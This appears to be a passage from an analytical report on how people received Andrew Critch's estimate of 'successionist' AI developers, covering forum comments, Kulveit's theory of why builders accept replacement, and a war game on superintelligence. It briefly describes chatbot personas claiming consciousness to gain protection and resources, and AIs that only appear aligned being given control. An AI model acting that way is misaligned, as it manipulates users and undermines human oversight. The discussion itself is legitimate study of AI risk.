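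Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking what researchers want. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Asked when we should build AGI, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Many people who want AGI quickly expect it to cure diseases or make everyone richer, so the 23% are not necessarily successionists.

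Field also asked for reactions to nine statements about AI, none of which concerned replacement. The most relevant is that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about, and 57% agreed. Defenders of succession often start from this premise, but the answers by profession suggest that a person can take the welfare of machines seriously and also want very much for humanity to survive. AI safety researchers agreed with the statement most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they also agreed most strongly that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, averaging 4.71. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so these averages are rough.

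## How others received the reports

Readers of Critch's October 2024 post argued with his forecast and his business plan, and some liked his new word, successionism. No commenter asked how he arrived at his estimate of how many AI developers feel okay with causing human extinction.

### The discussion under the post

*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* received 188 points and 40 comments on LessWrong. One commenter called successionism "a valuable new word", and another praised Critch for the term and for listing the attitudes behind it.

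Most of the criticism concerned the plan to protect humanity through health care. One reader offered to bet that the plan would prove flawed once Critch described it more concretely, because they found the idea of a "balance" between industries serving humans and industries serving AI suspiciously abstract. Another thought mental health would be a better field than physical health, since emotionally secure decision-makers cooperate more easily. Someone looking back at the post later wrote that they still didn't believe its theory of change and doubted that it had convinced anyone to work on the problem for the right reasons.

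The longest exchange was about whether governments should pause AI development or nationalize it, and had little to do with Critch's post. One commenter asserted that the leaders of all the major AI companies were "actively excited about" an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. Another asked for evidence and suggested that a recent OpenAI paper showed the company was not trying as hard as it could. The first conceded that it is hard to know what the labs are planning in secret. Nobody in the thread challenged Critch's own claim about what insiders want in this way.

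One commenter quoted Critch's remark that he had met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future. The commenter accepted the remark without question and focused on his own alternative, in which a few brave people would enhance themselves to keep up with AI, first as cyborgs and later as digital minds. The vast majority would stay as they are, "at the mercy of the transhumans and the AI". He admitted this was risky. He is not a successionist in Critch's sense, because he expects ordinary humans to survive.

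The estimate may have drawn no comment because it takes up only one sentence of a long post. Some readers may also have heard such remarks themselves and found it unsurprising. Others already feared what AI companies were doing, and may have checked the claim less carefully because it fit what they believed. But no commenter reported having heard anything similar, so the thread does not corroborate Critch. Nobody mentioned Tallinn's talk at the United Nations.

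Critch wrote mainly for effective altruists, but the copy of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum did not prompt a discussion of the estimate either. A reader there asked Critch for his median dates for superintelligent AI and for his own death, and offered to bet with him if either date was only a few years away.

### Mowshowitz and Duvenaud

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, linked to the post in *AI #92* on 28 November 2024. In a section about jobs, he wrote that Critch was building an AI doctor to assist human doctors. He did not mention successionism or the estimate.

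Elsewhere in the same issue, Mowshowitz described a weekend at The Curve, a conference meant to bring together people who worry about AI and people who see things differently, including effective accelerationists. He had hoped to hear the opinions that make him "want to yell and throw things", partly to learn how to answer them, but they "did not show up". He found one man who is maddening online "totally reasonable and great" in person. Mowshowitz partly blamed himself for not pushing harder. One weekend is weak evidence against nine years of Critch's conversations, but it shows that two well-connected people can form very different impressions of the field.

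A March 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also linked to Critch's post. In an online comment, Duvenaud wrote that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs for any details of a good future after AGI. He said almost none of them had thought about it nearly as much as the person he was replying to.

Duvenaud describes inattention, which is not enough to make someone a successionist. He and Critch could both be right, since a lab might employ a few people who accept extinction and many who have not thought about it. Duvenaud's evidence has much the same weaknesses as Critch's, because he does not say how many conversations he had or name the people involved. However, he did ask many people roughly the same question, and Critch does not say that he did.

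Duvenaud also fears a gradual loss of human power, but his explanation doesn't depend on successionists. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said. If AI does the work, governments lose that reason to look after people. Citizens whose only income came from the state might have to become something like full-time activists to keep it. If Duvenaud is right, the danger Critch describes would remain even if Critch's estimate were far too high.

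### The figure of 5-10%

A similar number has circulated without a source. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, were discussing whether the future should be human, and whether Elon Musk had been right to fall out with Larry Page over that question. One reader thought it weird to end a friendship over something so far-fetched. He had just been to a large machine learning conference, where the people he met put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2040 at a few percent at most. A commenter asked whether it didn't make him angry that "5-10% of people in AI development" would find it acceptable for AGI to replace humans.

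Unless the comment was very late, this figure cannot have come from Critch's October post, because Alexander published the post under discussion in January 2024, about nine months before Critch published his estimate. Critch may have said something similar earlier and elsewhere, or the commenter may have heard it from someone else. The commenter may also have confused it with another statistic, since the big survey of AI researchers published in January 2024 had median estimates of 5% and 10% for the *probability* of extinction or something comparably bad.

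The commenter gave a range of 5% to 10%, while Critch's was 1% to 10%. Anyone who treated the two as the same estimate would raise Critch's lower bound to 5% and might also think that two people had made the estimate independently.

Another commenter in the discussion said that many people in their social circle think that humanity is a force for bad, because of human suffering and the harm we do to animals, and that we should consider making ourselves extinct. The commenter did not say that any of these people build AI.

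The later use of Critch's word, "successionism", is easier to trace than that of the number. An essayist on LessWrong credits him with naming the idea and distinguishes two kinds. In "control" successionism, AI makes the decisions about the future, while in "experiential" successionism, no people are left and only AI systems have experiences that matter. The essayist thinks successionists still seem few but are gaining influence among those who shape AI, and gives no percentage.

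Several readers disagreed with that essay. One said he felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs. He cared about his own survival but not about his "line of existence", and would rather spend his time on things like robots than on having children. Another could imagine people coming to prefer a compassionate, poetic future AI to any child they might have, and letting it continue as their descendant. Both readers publicly expressed views close to what Critch heard in private, though neither wrote that he would accept extinction within our lifetimes.

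### Why builders might come to accept replacement

In October 2025, a year after Critch's post, Jan Kulveit offered an explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* of why people who build AI might accept human replacement. He sets aside whether the view is true and asks why it would spread, though he says he considers it false and dangerous.

He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that removes the clash tends to spread whether or not it is true. Most ideas people try fail to remove it and disappear, but if enough people share the discomfort, someone will eventually find one that works.

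According to Kulveit, most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that we would probably not stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours. They are speeding up the arrival of such minds anyway, which is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is also sad, and thinking about extinction is dreadful. People want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. An idea that resolved these tensions would have to present the builder as a hero and the future as good.

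Kulveit says the components of such an idea are already in circulation. Some make humanity seem less worth keeping, as when Dan Faggella, who organized the "Worthy Successor" symposium, wrote of "dumb apes". Others make humanity's successor seem more worthy, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". Still others make the change seem inevitable, leaving only the choice of whether to speed it up. Kulveit adds that chatbots may now spread these ideas too, because a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user can gain protection and resources.

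If the theory is right, acceptance of replacement should be most common inside the labs and should spread as AGI approaches. Builders who believe the risk is small should need it less, since they have less discomfort to relieve. The theory fits some of Critch's six attitudes better than others. Thinking of AI systems as humanity's children makes building them seem admirable, but an egoist doesn't need to see the work that way. The theory does not predict how many people will become successionists, because there are easier ways to relieve the discomfort, such as deciding that it is better for "the good guys" to develop AGI or that safety work has to be done close to the frontier.

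One reader accused Kulveit of psychologizing his opponents before answering their arguments. The reader said the same post could be written about AI safety, whose supporters also get to be heroes in a story about the fate of the world. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about ideas of doom and a bunch of notes on them, and he accepted that he should have used several examples. Another reader defended him, saying that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that he had shown how someone becomes one of them.

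The criticism is fair when the question is whether successionism is true, since a belief can be both comforting and correct. It matters less when the question is how many insiders hold the belief, because there the causes are what one wants to know. If discomfort can lead builders to accept replacement, fear can also lead AI safety researchers who hear reports like Critch's to believe too readily that builders have accepted it.

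A different objection weakens Kulveit's prediction more. A commenter thought that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they assume from the start that progress is good and don't seriously consider the downsides. If so, working at a lab would not push people toward the view. The labs might still contain many successionists, but only because people enthusiastic about technology choose to work there.

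Kulveit also listed arguments against replacement, including that humanity might one day choose a handover but should first become much wiser. One reader found this too generous, guessing that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing even if humans had already become as intelligent as they could ever be. A more sympathetic reader, who favours a union of humans and AI, said that AI successionism "can still preserve humanity". Critch defines successionism in a way that rules this out, so even people debating the subject at length were using his word for different things.

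### The May 2023 statement and handing over control

The heads of the leading labs have publicly opposed the position Critch describes. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It would be odd for someone who accepted extinction to sign this. But signing required little of them, and they could speak only for themselves, while Critch's estimate is about AI developers in general.

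The statement is about extinction, so a person could sign it and still want AI to make many of humanity's decisions. Letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. But someone who wants AI to govern is still not a successionist if they expect people to survive.

Someone might favour government by AI because they expect a superintelligent system to take better care of people than politicians do. In the LessWrong essayist's terms, this would be control successionism but not experiential successionism.

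People might also hand over control without wanting to. At The Curve, Mowshowitz played OpenAI in a war game about the arrival of superintelligence, and Kulveit played the AIs. Mowshowitz concluded that everyone will delegate to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because anyone who refuses will lose to somebody who doesn't. Humanity did well, but only because a die roll at the start had given the AIs good values. He thought the game would have ended badly with a worse roll, even though none of the players had set out to accept extinction.
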